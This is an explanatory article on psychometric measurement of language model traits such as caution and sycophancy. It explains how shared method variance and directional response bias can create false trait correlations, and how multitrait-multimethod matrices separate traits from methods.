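# Shared method variance and multitrait-multimethod designs for language model traits

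## How traits of language models are scored and why the scores can correlate falsely

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers and researchers describe these models by their traits as well as their abilities. A model may be cautious, for instance, or sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. A trait here is a lasting tendency of a model and does not imply an inner life. To measure traits, researchers have borrowed heavily from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the resulting field. The borrowed methods have one of the oldest problems in human testing. When researchers score two traits with the same instrument, the scores can correlate because of the instrument,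 even if the traits are unrelated. Psychologists call the cause shared method variance.

A trait score is a number that summarises a model's responses to a set of test items, each of which is one question or task. A single score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, so a study of traits needs a set of respondents. These can be models from different companies or variants of one model that researchers make by fine-tuning.

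Training usually has two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. In fine-tuning, or post-training, the model is trained further on a smaller, more selective dataset to follow instructions or behave in a particular way. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it again, and a few dozen examples may be enough to change its behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested whether training one trait changes others, an effect they call spillover. For each of 24 traits, including risk affinity and certainty, they fine-tuned a model on 50 demonstration answers that expressed the trait, then scored the new variant on all 24.

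Scores of this kind fill a table with one row for each variant and one column for each trait. The variance of a column is the average squared deviation of its scores from their mean, and it measures how much the variants differ. The covariance of two columns is the average product of each variant's deviations from the two column means. It is positive when variants that score above the mean on one trait tend to score above the mean on the other. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation depends only on differences between variants, so an instrument that added ten points to every variant's score would not change any correlation.

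### Five ways to score caution

The most familiar method is self-report on a Likert scale, a row of numbered options that usually runs from disagreement to agreement. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, presents a personality questionnaire that includes the statements "Make rash decisions" and "Act without thinking", each with a scale from 1 to 5. A researcher pastes a statement into a prompt and asks the model how accurately the statement describes it. Agreeing with either of these statements indicates less caution, so the scorer reverses the number (a 2 becomes a 4) before averaging.

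In multiple-choice items, the model makes a decision instead of describing itself. An item for caution might read: "Option A pays 50 dollars for certain. Option B pays 120 dollars if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Which do you choose?" The score is the share of such items on which the model chooses the safe option. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave similar lottery choices to 56 models. They point out that the risky option must be labeled A in some problems and B in others, because otherwise researchers can't tell a preference for one letter from a preference about risk.

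Neither format looks much like ordinary use, where people describe a situation and the model writes several paragraphs. A free-form scenario comes closer: "I have 20,000 dollars in savings and want to put all of it into my cousin's restaurant. How should I go about it?" In most large studies, a second language model, called an LLM judge, scores the reply against a written rubric. Hunter and colleagues had their judge first rate whether each reply gave any evidence about the trait, and they discarded replies that fell below 50 out of 100. The judge then scored the remaining replies from 0 to 100 on the trait.

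A program can also score the same reply about the restaurant for caution by counting words such as "might", "risk" and "carefully" per hundred words. Ye and colleagues describe studies that score text this way with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program with ready-made word lists for psychological categories. They also note that word lists miss nuance. The caution score above, for instance, would count both "might" and "risk" in "you might as well risk it", which encourages taking a risk.

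The last method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of its text. Researchers can average the activations recorded under an instruction to be cautious and those recorded under an instruction to be reckless, then subtract one average from the other to get a trait direction. To score a variant, they give it a neutral prompt, such as "Plan a day trip to the mountains", and calculate how far its activations lie along that direction. *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares techniques for increasing or decreasing a behaviour in a model, including directions of this type for traits such as sycophancy. Measuring traits with these directions is a small extension of that use.

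"Method" means everything about how a trait is measured apart from the trait itself. This includes which of these five is used, the item format, who or what wrote the items, how a program extracts the answer, and how the answer is scored. Two scenario tests with entirely different questions still share part of their method if the same judge grades both.

### The additive score model

Psychometricians usually express the problem in one line:

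score = trait + method + error

The trait part of a score is what the researcher wants to measure. The method part is how much the measurement method raises or lowers a particular respondent's score regardless of the trait. Error is whatever would not recur if the measurement were repeated, such as the effect of randomness in a model's word choice. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the evaluation of language models. Meyer and colleagues apply a finer version to single questionnaire answers, in which the method part is each model's tendency to answer toward one end of the scale.

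Suppose that one questionnaire measures both caution (C) and sycophancy (S) across many variants. Writing X for a score, T for a trait part, M for the method part and E for error, the two scores of any variant are

X_C = T_C + M + E_C

X_S = T_S + M + E_S

The same M stands in both lines, because the same questionnaire produced both scores. Covariances can be expanded term by term, like a product of two brackets. If error is unrelated to everything else, and the method part is unrelated to either trait, all the mixed terms are zero and two remain:

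cov(X_C, X_S) = cov(T_C, T_S) + var(M)

The second term is the covariance of a quantity with itself, which is its variance, so it cannot be negative. It does not depend on how the traits are related.

Suppose each score has trait variance 0.5, method variance 0.3 and error variance 0.2. The total is 1, so the covariance between two scores equals their correlation. If caution and sycophancy are unrelated, cov(T_C, T_S) is zero, and two scores from the same method correlate at 0 + 0.3 = 0.30. A researcher who saw this correlation might well report, wrongly, that cautious variants tend to be sycophantic. If a questionnaire measures caution, judge-scored scenarios measure sycophancy, and the two methods have nothing in common, then the method parts of the scores have zero covariance and the correlation between the scores is 0.

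The same arithmetic shows what happens when the traits really are related:

| True correlation of the traits | Correlation of scores, same method | Correlation of scores, unrelated methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The correlations in the right-hand column are free of the artifact, but they are half their true values because only half of each score's variance comes from the trait. Those in the middle column are too high for weakly related traits and too low for strongly related ones. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is based on comparing correlations within and across methods.

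These proportions are invented, but they are not far from what psychologists find in people. Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged seven analyses of human data and arrived at 41% trait variance, 24% method variance and 33% error. An earlier review, by Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, gives a general formula that also covers methods which overlap only in part:

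observed correlation = r_T × √(t₁t₂) + r_M × √(m₁m₂)

Here r_T is the true correlation between the traits, r_M is the correlation between the methods, and t and m are the shares of each measure's variance due to trait and method. For attitude scales, the typical values are t = 0.298, m = 0.407 and r_M = 0.556. With these values, two unrelated attitudes would show a correlation of 0.23, and two perfectly correlated attitudes would show a correlation of only 0.52. These figures may not hold for language models, whose answering habits have other causes.

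The simple model also assumes that the method changes both traits' scores by the same amount, but the amounts can differ. If the method part enters the caution score with weight a and the sycophancy score with weight b, the artifact becomes a × b × var(M). It is zero when the method doesn't affect one of the scores, and negative when the weights have opposite signs. Opposite signs can easily occur. For example, a variant inclined to agree with everything gets a low caution score on the two questionnaire statements above, but a high sycophancy score on a scale where agreement raises the score. With weights of −1 and 1, unrelated traits would correlate at −0.30, and the researcher would report a trade-off between them.

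Some psychologists think the worry about shared method variance is exaggerated, and a few have called it an urban legend. The 2024 review argues against this view, though it accepts that method effects differ between traits and can inflate a correlation, deflate it or leave it unchanged. There is at least reason to check for the problem in language models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores of 50 models on 45 questionnaires. A large amount of shared method variance would produce that pattern, and so would a real tendency that many of the questionnaires happen to measure.

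### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the measurement captures the intended trait. A highly reliable score can still have low validity if it consistently measures something else.

In the worked example, a second run of the same questionnaire would have new error but the same trait and method parts, so the two runs would correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. Most researchers would call that good reliability, but more than a third of the repeatable variance comes from the method. Answers can even be perfectly repeatable and carry no information about personality, as when five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested each gave the same number for every item of a 300-item questionnaire, including items that contradict each other.

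Internal consistency, the extent to which the items of one test agree with each other, has the same weakness, because a shared answering habit makes items agree just as a shared trait would. Ye and colleagues report that models often show high internal consistency on closed-choice personality tests (above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, the usual index) but give inconsistent results across different versions of a test. Agreement between judges can also reflect a shared bias. When Hunter and colleagues had a second judge model rescore 1,200 replies with the same prompts, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on the peculiarities of one judge, but it cannot rule out a preference that both judges share, perhaps for longer replies, or one that the rubric itself introduces.

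### Why fine-tuned variants are exposed

Shared method variance can create false correlations even among variants of a single model that answer the same items. If the method contributed the same amount to every variant's score, it could not create a correlation. But although the variants start from the same parameters, fine-tuning can change how each one handles a format, so the method's contribution can differ between them.

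In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions into four formats with the same content: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on multiple-choice questions alone. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2% on multiple choice, but stayed at 26.6% on open-ended questions and fell from 24.8% to 22.6% on fill-in-the-blank. The share of questions it could answer in all four formats stayed at 12.1%. Testing only with multiple choice would have overstated how much the model had learned. The experiment tested knowledge rather than traits, but a trait score from multiple-choice items also depends on how the model handles that format.

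Instruction tuning can also change a model's answering habits. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions for which "yes" and "no" were equally often correct. On one reading-comprehension set, the bias they measured in Llama3.1-8B amounts to giving one of the two answers about 91% of the time in the base version and about 63% in the tuned version. When they applied one model's correction for this bias to another model in the same family, it kept most of its benefit in only 105 of 1,008 attempts. The method part of a score can therefore differ a good deal even between closely related models, and measuring it once on the starting model will often not be enough.

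Suppose four variants of a model are equally cautious and equally sycophantic, and fine-tuning has made them differ only in how readily they agree with questionnaire statements. On a questionnaire where agreement raises both trait scores, this difference adds 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 points to the variants' scores on a five-point scale. Their caution scores are 3.0, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.9, and their sycophancy scores are 2.4, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.3. The two sets of scores correlate at 1.00, although the variants do not differ in either trait. If a researcher had tried to make the fourth variant more cautious, the scores would seem to show that the training worked and also made the model more sycophantic. Scenarios graded by a judge would show neither change, provided that the readiness to agree with questionnaire statements did not carry over into the model's free-form replies.

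## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix separates traits from methods

Checking a questionnaire against judge-scored scenarios is a simple case of a more general design. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix.

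Psychologists suspected shared method variance long before the multitrait-multimethod matrix was introduced, but mostly from common sense. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this was too high to be real and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every specific rating. This argument requires already knowing roughly how closely the traits are related, and nobody knows this for caution and sycophancy in language models.

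### Four kinds of entry

Suppose a researcher scores every fine-tuned variant four times: for caution and sycophancy on a questionnaire, and for both again in free-form scenarios graded by an LLM judge. Each score has trait variance 0.5, method variance 0.3 and error variance 0.2, as before. This time the two traits really do correlate, at 0.40, and the two methods have nothing in common. The matrix then has four kinds of entry:

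| Entry | Campbell and Fiske's term | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | reliability | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80 |
| Same trait, different methods | validity value | 0.50 |
| Different traits, same method | heterotrait-monomethod value | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.50 |
| Different traits, different methods | heterotrait-heteromethod value | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |

Laid out in full, with the reliabilities in brackets on the diagonal, the matrix looks like this:

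| | Caution, questionnaire | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Caution, scenarios | Sycophancy, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Caution, scenarios | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Sycophancy, scenarios | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

The matrix grows quickly with more traits. If Hunter and colleagues had measured their 24 traits with a second method, they would have had 48 scores and 1,128 correlations. Only 24 of those correlations would have been between two measures of the same trait.

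### Campbell and Fiske's criteria

Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria for reading a matrix. First, the same-trait, different-method correlations should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Such correlations are evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods agree about which respondents have more of the trait. The example meets this criterion at 0.50. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity, the evidence that measures of different traits measure different things.

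The second criterion is that each same-trait correlation should exceed the different-trait, different-method correlations in its row and column. For instance, variants' questionnaire scores for caution should correlate more strongly with their caution in the scenarios than with their sycophancy there. The example meets this criterion too, since 0.50 exceeds 0.20. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, sometimes despite substantial same-trait correlations, though they concede that it may seem too obvious to state.

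Under the third criterion, a score should correlate more highly with another method's score for the same trait than with the same method's score for a different trait. Here the example fails by a tie, because both correlations are 0.50. If t is the trait variance, m the method variance and r the true correlation between the traits, the criterion amounts to

t > r × t + m, or t × (1 − r) > m

In the example, the left side of the second inequality is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which equals the method variance, so the instruments fail. If the traits were unrelated, the left side would be 0.50 and the same instruments would pass. A failure can therefore mean strong method effects, closely related traits, or both. Failures are also common. With the average proportions that Podsakoff and colleagues found in human data (41% trait variance and 24% method variance), any two traits with a true correlation above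 about 0.41 would fail.

The last criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the researcher uses. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits have only one correlation between them. If confidence correlates more strongly with sycophancy than with caution in a questionnaire, the same order should appear in the scenarios, even if all the correlations are lower there. Campbell and Fiske checked this with 124 clinical psychology students, who had rated themselves and their teammates on 22 traits. Across the 231 pairs of traits, the correlations from the self-ratings and those from the teammates' ratings correlated at 0.84. That is strong agreement, although both sets of ratings could reflect shared beliefs about which traits go together.

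### From comparisons to estimates

The criteria only compare correlations, but under the additive score model a researcher can also work backwards to the quantities behind them. The different-trait, different-method correlation of 0.20 is free of method variance but too low. The same-trait correlation of 0.50 shows by how much, because it equals the trait's share of each score's variance. Dividing one by the other gives

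0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

which is the true correlation. If the four scores contain different proportions of trait variance, the calculation takes one more step. The researcher multiplies the two different-trait, different-method correlations together, divides by the product of the two same-trait correlations, and takes the square root. The unequal proportions cancel.

The method variance is the correlation between two traits within a method minus their correlation across methods. If two traits correlate at 0.50 within a method and at 0.20 across methods, the method contributed the 0.30 difference. Campbell and Fiske read their invented matrix this way, comparing a correlation of 0.51 within one method with 0.22 across two.

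Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe a real case in which five raters judged employees on four dimensions of performance, with each rater treated as a method. The correlations averaged 0.42 for the same dimension and different raters, 0.52 for different dimensions and the same rater, and 0.29 when both differed. Subtracting gives an estimate of 0.52 − 0.29 = 0.23 for the share of variance due to halo. If the raters' biases are independent, dividing gives an estimate of about 0.29 / 0.42 = 0.69 for the true correlation between dimensions.

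When Campbell and Fiske collected matrices from the literature, they usually found more method variance than trait variance. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. Each rating correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. Anyone who had seen only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that the four traits were strongly related.

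### Methods that overlap

These calculations assume that the methods are independent. Suppose instead that the method parts of the questionnaire and scenario scores correlate at 0.5, perhaps because fine-tuning has made some variants more agreeable in both formats. The covariance between the method parts is then 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is added to every correlation between the two methods. The same-trait correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.65, and the different-trait correlation from 0.20 to 0.35. The estimate of the true correlation becomes 0.35 / 0.65 = 0.54 instead of 0.40.

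| Correlation between the methods | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, different methods | Estimated trait correlation | Estimated method variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0 |

The overlap also makes the matrix look better. Correlations within each method stay at 0.50, so the third criterion, which failed on a tie when the methods were independent, now passes with 0.65 against 0.50. The estimated method variance falls by half, although the real amount is unchanged. In the bottom row, where the two methods share all their method variance, the researcher would estimate it as zero.

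Overlap between the methods raises the same-trait and different-trait correlations across methods equally, so the gap between them stays at 0.30 in every row. Campbell and Fiske concluded that researchers can usually hope to show only relative validity, meaning that two measures of a trait have something in common beyond their shared method variance. Even a correlation of zero between different traits across methods does not prove that the traits are independent of each other and the methods are too. If the true trait correlation in the example were −0.30, its contribution of −0.15 would cancel the 0.15 from the overlapping methods.

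Two questionnaires are a weak pair for this reason. They typically use the same kind of statement and the same numbered scale, so a variant that favours high numbers on one will probably favour them on the other. The problem appears in human data that Campbell and Fiske took from the psychologist John Carroll, in which five traits were measured by a personality inventory, self-ratings and peer ratings. Same-trait correlations average 0.52 and different-trait correlations 0.27 between the inventory and the self-ratings, which are both self-reports. The averages are 0.33 and 0.14 between the inventory and the peer ratings, and 0.39 and 0.16 between the self-ratings and the peer ratings. The two self-reports agree best, but they also have the highest ratio of different-trait to same-trait correlations, about 0.5 compared with about 0.4 for the other pairs, which is the direction of error that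 the worked example predicts.

Shared method variance can also make a test look more valid than it is. In *Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, Schimmack reanalysed data on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people respond. A statistical model that assumed practically no shared method variance among several versions of the test estimated that 43% of the variance in the race version was valid. A model that allowed for shared method variance fitted the data better and lowered the estimate to 22%.

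The matrix cannot always show whether a correlation comes from the traits or the methods. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. The different-trait correlations across the two formats were 0.49 and 0.45, nearly as high as the same-trait correlations of 0.61 and 0.51. The calculation above gives a true correlation of 0.84 between the two kinds of knowledge. Workshop experience could explain this, since it teaches both. But the correlation could also come from the multiple-choice format and type of answer sheet that both tests shared, or from differences in how seriously people take a test. Campbell and Fiske saw no way to choose between these explanations without methods that differed more.

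They advise varying the stimuli, the people who provide the observations and the scoring procedure. For language models, a numbered questionnaire and judge-scored scenarios make a better pair than two questionnaires, though they could still overlap, for instance if one model wrote the items for both. It also helps to score each trait in a separate task, rather than having an LLM judge score caution and sycophancy in a single prompt. In one study, when observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness (roughly, how many others a person likes) in the same task, the two traits correlated at 0.84 and 0.73. The correlations were only 0.47 and 0.32 when the scores for the two traits came from separate tasks.

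### The Big Five as a precedent

Personality psychologists have long argued about whether correlations between traits are real or an artifact. Their most widely used scheme, the Big Five, consists of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Psychologists first thought of these as independent, but scores for them regularly correlate. This could be because broader traits lie behind the five, or because people answer questionnaires in ways that make the scores correlate.

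In *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five* (2012), Chang, Connelly and Geeza examined how much of the correlation between the Big Five traits is due to method effects. They applied a multitrait-multimethod approach to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, including some that compared self-reports with ratings by other people. Two answers from one rater are more likely to reflect the same habit than answers from two different raters. One rater's score for a person's extraversion should therefore correlate somewhat with another rater's score for that person's openness if a broader trait is responsible, but not if rating habits alone produce the correlations.

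Researchers disagree about whether correlations among the Big Five traits are a method effect. In *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, Biesanz and West (2004) found moderate correlations among the traits within self-reports. When they combined ratings by the person, a peer and a parent, the raters agreed about each trait, but they found no evidence that different traits correlated across raters. This pattern suggests that the correlations within self-reports are a method effect. In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?*, DeYoung, Tai and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after analysing meta-analytic data and samples from the United States and Croatia.

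DeYoung and colleagues controlled for three sources of false correlation between the Big Five traits. They adjusted each person's answers for a general tendency to agree, and they used several raters to remove individual biases, including the wish to make a good impression. They also allowed single items to reflect more than one trait, so that an item mixing two traits would not make the traits themselves seem related. After these controls, the traits still correlated in two groups, one containing conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism, and the other containing extraversion and openness. The two groups did not consistently correlate with each other, which counts against a single general factor behind all five traits.

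Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. If two traits truly correlate at 0.20 and half the variance of each score comes from the trait, the expected correlation across raters is 0.10. A study would need about 400 people for a correlation that small to reach twice its standard error, so a smaller study could easily miss a real relationship. The newer result is also consistent with method effects, since a single questionnaire can inflate the correlation between traits that are truly related.

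### Objections and a modern revision

Schmitt and Stults report that early critics of the original criteria objected to the lack of any way to quantify how well a matrix meets them. A same-trait correlation "should be higher" than its neighbours, but Campbell and Fiske gave no rule for how much higher, or for how many exceptions to tolerate. They left out summary statistics on purpose because they thought that psychologists should be improving their tests instead of passing final judgment on them, and that a close look at the matrix would show which methods to replace. This is a reasonable defence for someone designing a test, but it doesn't help a researcher who must decide whether training for caution also changed sycophancy.

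In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the matrix and the logic of its criteria but add formal tests. They average the correlations of each kind, subtract one average from another and calculate a standard error for the difference. They also include a fifth guideline, that the average correlation among traits measured by the same method should be similar across methods.

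Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. It covers five traits, such as academic self-concept and intrinsic motivation, each measured in five school subjects that serve as the methods. Correlations across subjects averaged 0.43 for the same trait and 0.15 for different traits, a difference of 0.28 with a standard error of 0.003. The data met the third criterion by only 0.04 overall, and in mathematics the margin was 0.00, a tie like the one in the worked example.

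Unequal reliabilities are a more serious difficulty, because they can make two equally good methods look different. Suppose the researcher collects so few scenario replies that the error variance of those scores rises from 0.2 to 1.2, and nothing else in the original example changes. The two traits still correlate at 0.50 on the questionnaire, but at only 0.25 in the scenarios. The same-trait correlation between methods falls to 0.35 and the different-trait correlation to 0.14. The questionnaire fails the third criterion badly and the scenarios pass it, although both methods have the same amounts of trait and method variance.

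Campbell and Fiske warned about this, and later researchers proposed dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which restores the tie in the example. Marsh and colleagues deal with the problem earlier by using several items for each combination of trait and method and fitting a latent-variable model, which estimates correlations between the underlying scores with measurement error removed. Their data had only one indicator per subject for achievement and aspirations, which limits the correction for those two. The simple ratio is less sensitive to this problem than the criteria. The extra error lowers both correlations in the same proportion, so 0.14 / 0.35 is still 0.40.

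The additive model may also be wrong. Schmitt and Stults note that the criteria rely on the implicit assumptions that a method influences all traits equally and that trait and method effects are unrelated. The first assumption fails when agreement bias raises one trait's score and lowers the other's. In the original example, the two questionnaire scores would then correlate at 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, even though the traits correlate at 0.40. Subtraction would give a meaningless negative method variance. The ratio uses only correlations between methods, so it would still be correct as long as the scenarios were free of the bias.

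Other interactions are harder to handle. A method might multiply the correlations between traits instead of adding a constant to them. If it doubled correlations of 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.20 and 0.60, subtraction would give a different method variance for each pair of traits. A trait might also appear under one method and not another. When two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske consider three possibilities: neither measures it well, only one does, or the supposed trait is a set of separate tendencies tied to particular situations. A model that is cautious on a questionnaire and reckless in scenarios could fit any of these.

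Marsh and colleagues argue that most standard latent-variable models for MTMM data assume additive effects and so cannot detect such interactions. They instead divide the variance in their matrix into four parts. A general tendency to score high or low accounts for 15%, differences specific to a trait for 28%, and differences specific to a school subject for 24%. Particular combinations of trait and subject account for the remaining 33%, so the interactions in this data set are too large to treat as a small correction.

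Their last change is to treat traits and methods symmetrically. Students' self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 is evidence of discriminant validity for someone studying traits, but it counts against the idea that attitudes to mathematics form a unit. Neither reading is obviously right, because school subjects are interesting in their own right. Campbell and Fiske had already observed that an answering habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. This matters for sycophancy in particular, because a readiness to agree with any statement in a questionnaire contaminates a caution score, but some researchers might count it as a form of sycophancy. They would have to decide this before building the matrix.

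For the revised approach, Marsh and colleagues recommend more than 200 respondents, at least three items for each combination of trait and method, and preferably at least three traits and three methods. Plisiecki and colleagues tested only 50 models, and Meyer and colleagues tested 56. With 50 independent respondents, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.45, so a researcher could not be sure whether the true correlation is positive or negative.

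## Answering habits and prompt format in questionnaire scores

Researchers still usually score language models' traits with questionnaires written for people, and two answering habits can make those scores correlate even when the traits don't. A directional response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale, or to choose one option label, regardless of the item's content. Self-presentation depends on that content. A model may agree with flattering statements and reject unflattering ones, or deny having feelings because it is an AI. Careful item design can cancel a directional bias but does much less to reduce self-presentation.

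Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found early signs of directional bias in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. The models they gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is very unusual in people. Such a habit creates false correlations only if models differ in how strongly they show it, and Meyer and colleagues set out to measure those differences.

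### Separating a trait from a direction of answering

An item is forward-keyed if agreement raises the trait score and reverse-keyed if agreement lowers it. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues write respondent i's answer to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait, b_i is the directional bias and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Because k_j multiplies the trait but not the bias, a higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

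Suppose a variant answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a neuroticism level of 4 and a bias of +0.5. Without noise, its forward-keyed answers average F = 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and its reverse-keyed answers average R = 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A researcher who sees only these two averages can recover both quantities:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2 = 3 + (4.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 4

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m = (4.5 + 2.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.5

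The same arithmetic applies to changes after training. Suppose training for caution raises a variant's average agreement by 0.8 points on forward-keyed caution statements and by 0.4 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference, 0.2, is a gain in caution, and half the sum, 0.6, is a gain in readiness to agree. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have shown the full 0.8 as a gain in caution.

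Across many respondents, the two averages also reveal whether the trait or the bias varies more. Since F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b, their covariance is

cov(F, R) = var(b) − var(θ)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and the correlation ρ between the averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. When trait and bias are independent and there are enough items to average out the noise, the correlation gives the bias's share of the systematic variance:

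bias share = var(b) / (var(θ) + var(b)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 0.09. In language models the correlation was +0.68, which gives a share of 0.84. Any remaining noise moves both correlations toward zero and both shares toward one half, so the real gap between people and models is probably a little wider.

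### How much of the difference between models is bias

The study tested 56 models, made up of 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones. Each model answered each item in a new conversation. Of the 29 instruments, five were the scales of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered, and 24 were risk-taking scales and tasks, which 1,507 people had also completed.

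On all five personality scales, the correlation between average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was negative in people and positive in models. Directional bias accounted for 9–16% of the systematic differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the range for models to about 78–87%. The sample includes several sizes from the same model families, so the models are not fully independent, and the uncertainty is larger than it would be with the same number of independent models.

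These percentages describe raw answers, and a finished trait score can contain much less bias. Reversing the numbers on reverse-keyed items also reverses the sign of the bias in them. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the finished score becomes

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b + error

Suppose that two scales measure unrelated traits, that the same bias affects both, and that bias and trait make up 84% and 16% of the systematic variance, as for neuroticism in models. Ignoring error, the false correlation between the two scores depends on the keying:

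| Share of reverse-keyed items | Weight of the bias in the score | Correlation between unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the neuroticism scale, 27 of the 60 items are reverse-keyed, which puts it in the 45% row. Scoring the whole scale removes nearly all of the directional bias, whereas scoring only the forward-keyed items measures mostly bias. The problem is therefore most serious for questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, which Meyer and colleagues note include many widely used instruments.

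The table also assumes that a model is biased in the same direction on both scales. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was most stable within a questionnaire and less stable between self-reports and behavioural tasks. Measuring one trait by questionnaire and the other by a choice task should therefore remove some, though perhaps not all, of the false correlation.

Directional bias also makes one-sided scales look more reliable than they are. Most reliability estimates are based on the average correlation between items. Across the 29 instruments, this average fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). On scales with almost no reverse-keyed items, the average was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average was about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. In people, the relationship was weaker (r = −0.41),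 and answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

The pattern persisted when the researchers changed how they asked the questions. They varied whether a model could see earlier items, whether they used its generated text or its probabilities for each option, and whether the options appeared in reverse order. In all ten conditions, the correlation between reverse keying and apparent consistency lay between −0.83 and −0.95. Reversing the options for every item cannot separate trait from bias, because all the items still run in the same direction. Reversing them for half the items might, and Meyer and colleagues suggest this as an easy remedy that nobody has yet tested.

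Trouble with negation does not explain the result either. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", which language models sometimes mishandle, but dropping the negated items changed the forward–reverse correlations by less than 0.1.

Among the open-weight models, larger models tended to have slightly less bias, but the correlation between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Because there were just ten proprietary models, this comparison is only a rough guide to the best current systems.

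### Which way models lean

The best-known directional bias in people is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a statement regardless of its content. Not all language models share it. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, some models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones, so the researchers doubt that training models to please users explains the bias.

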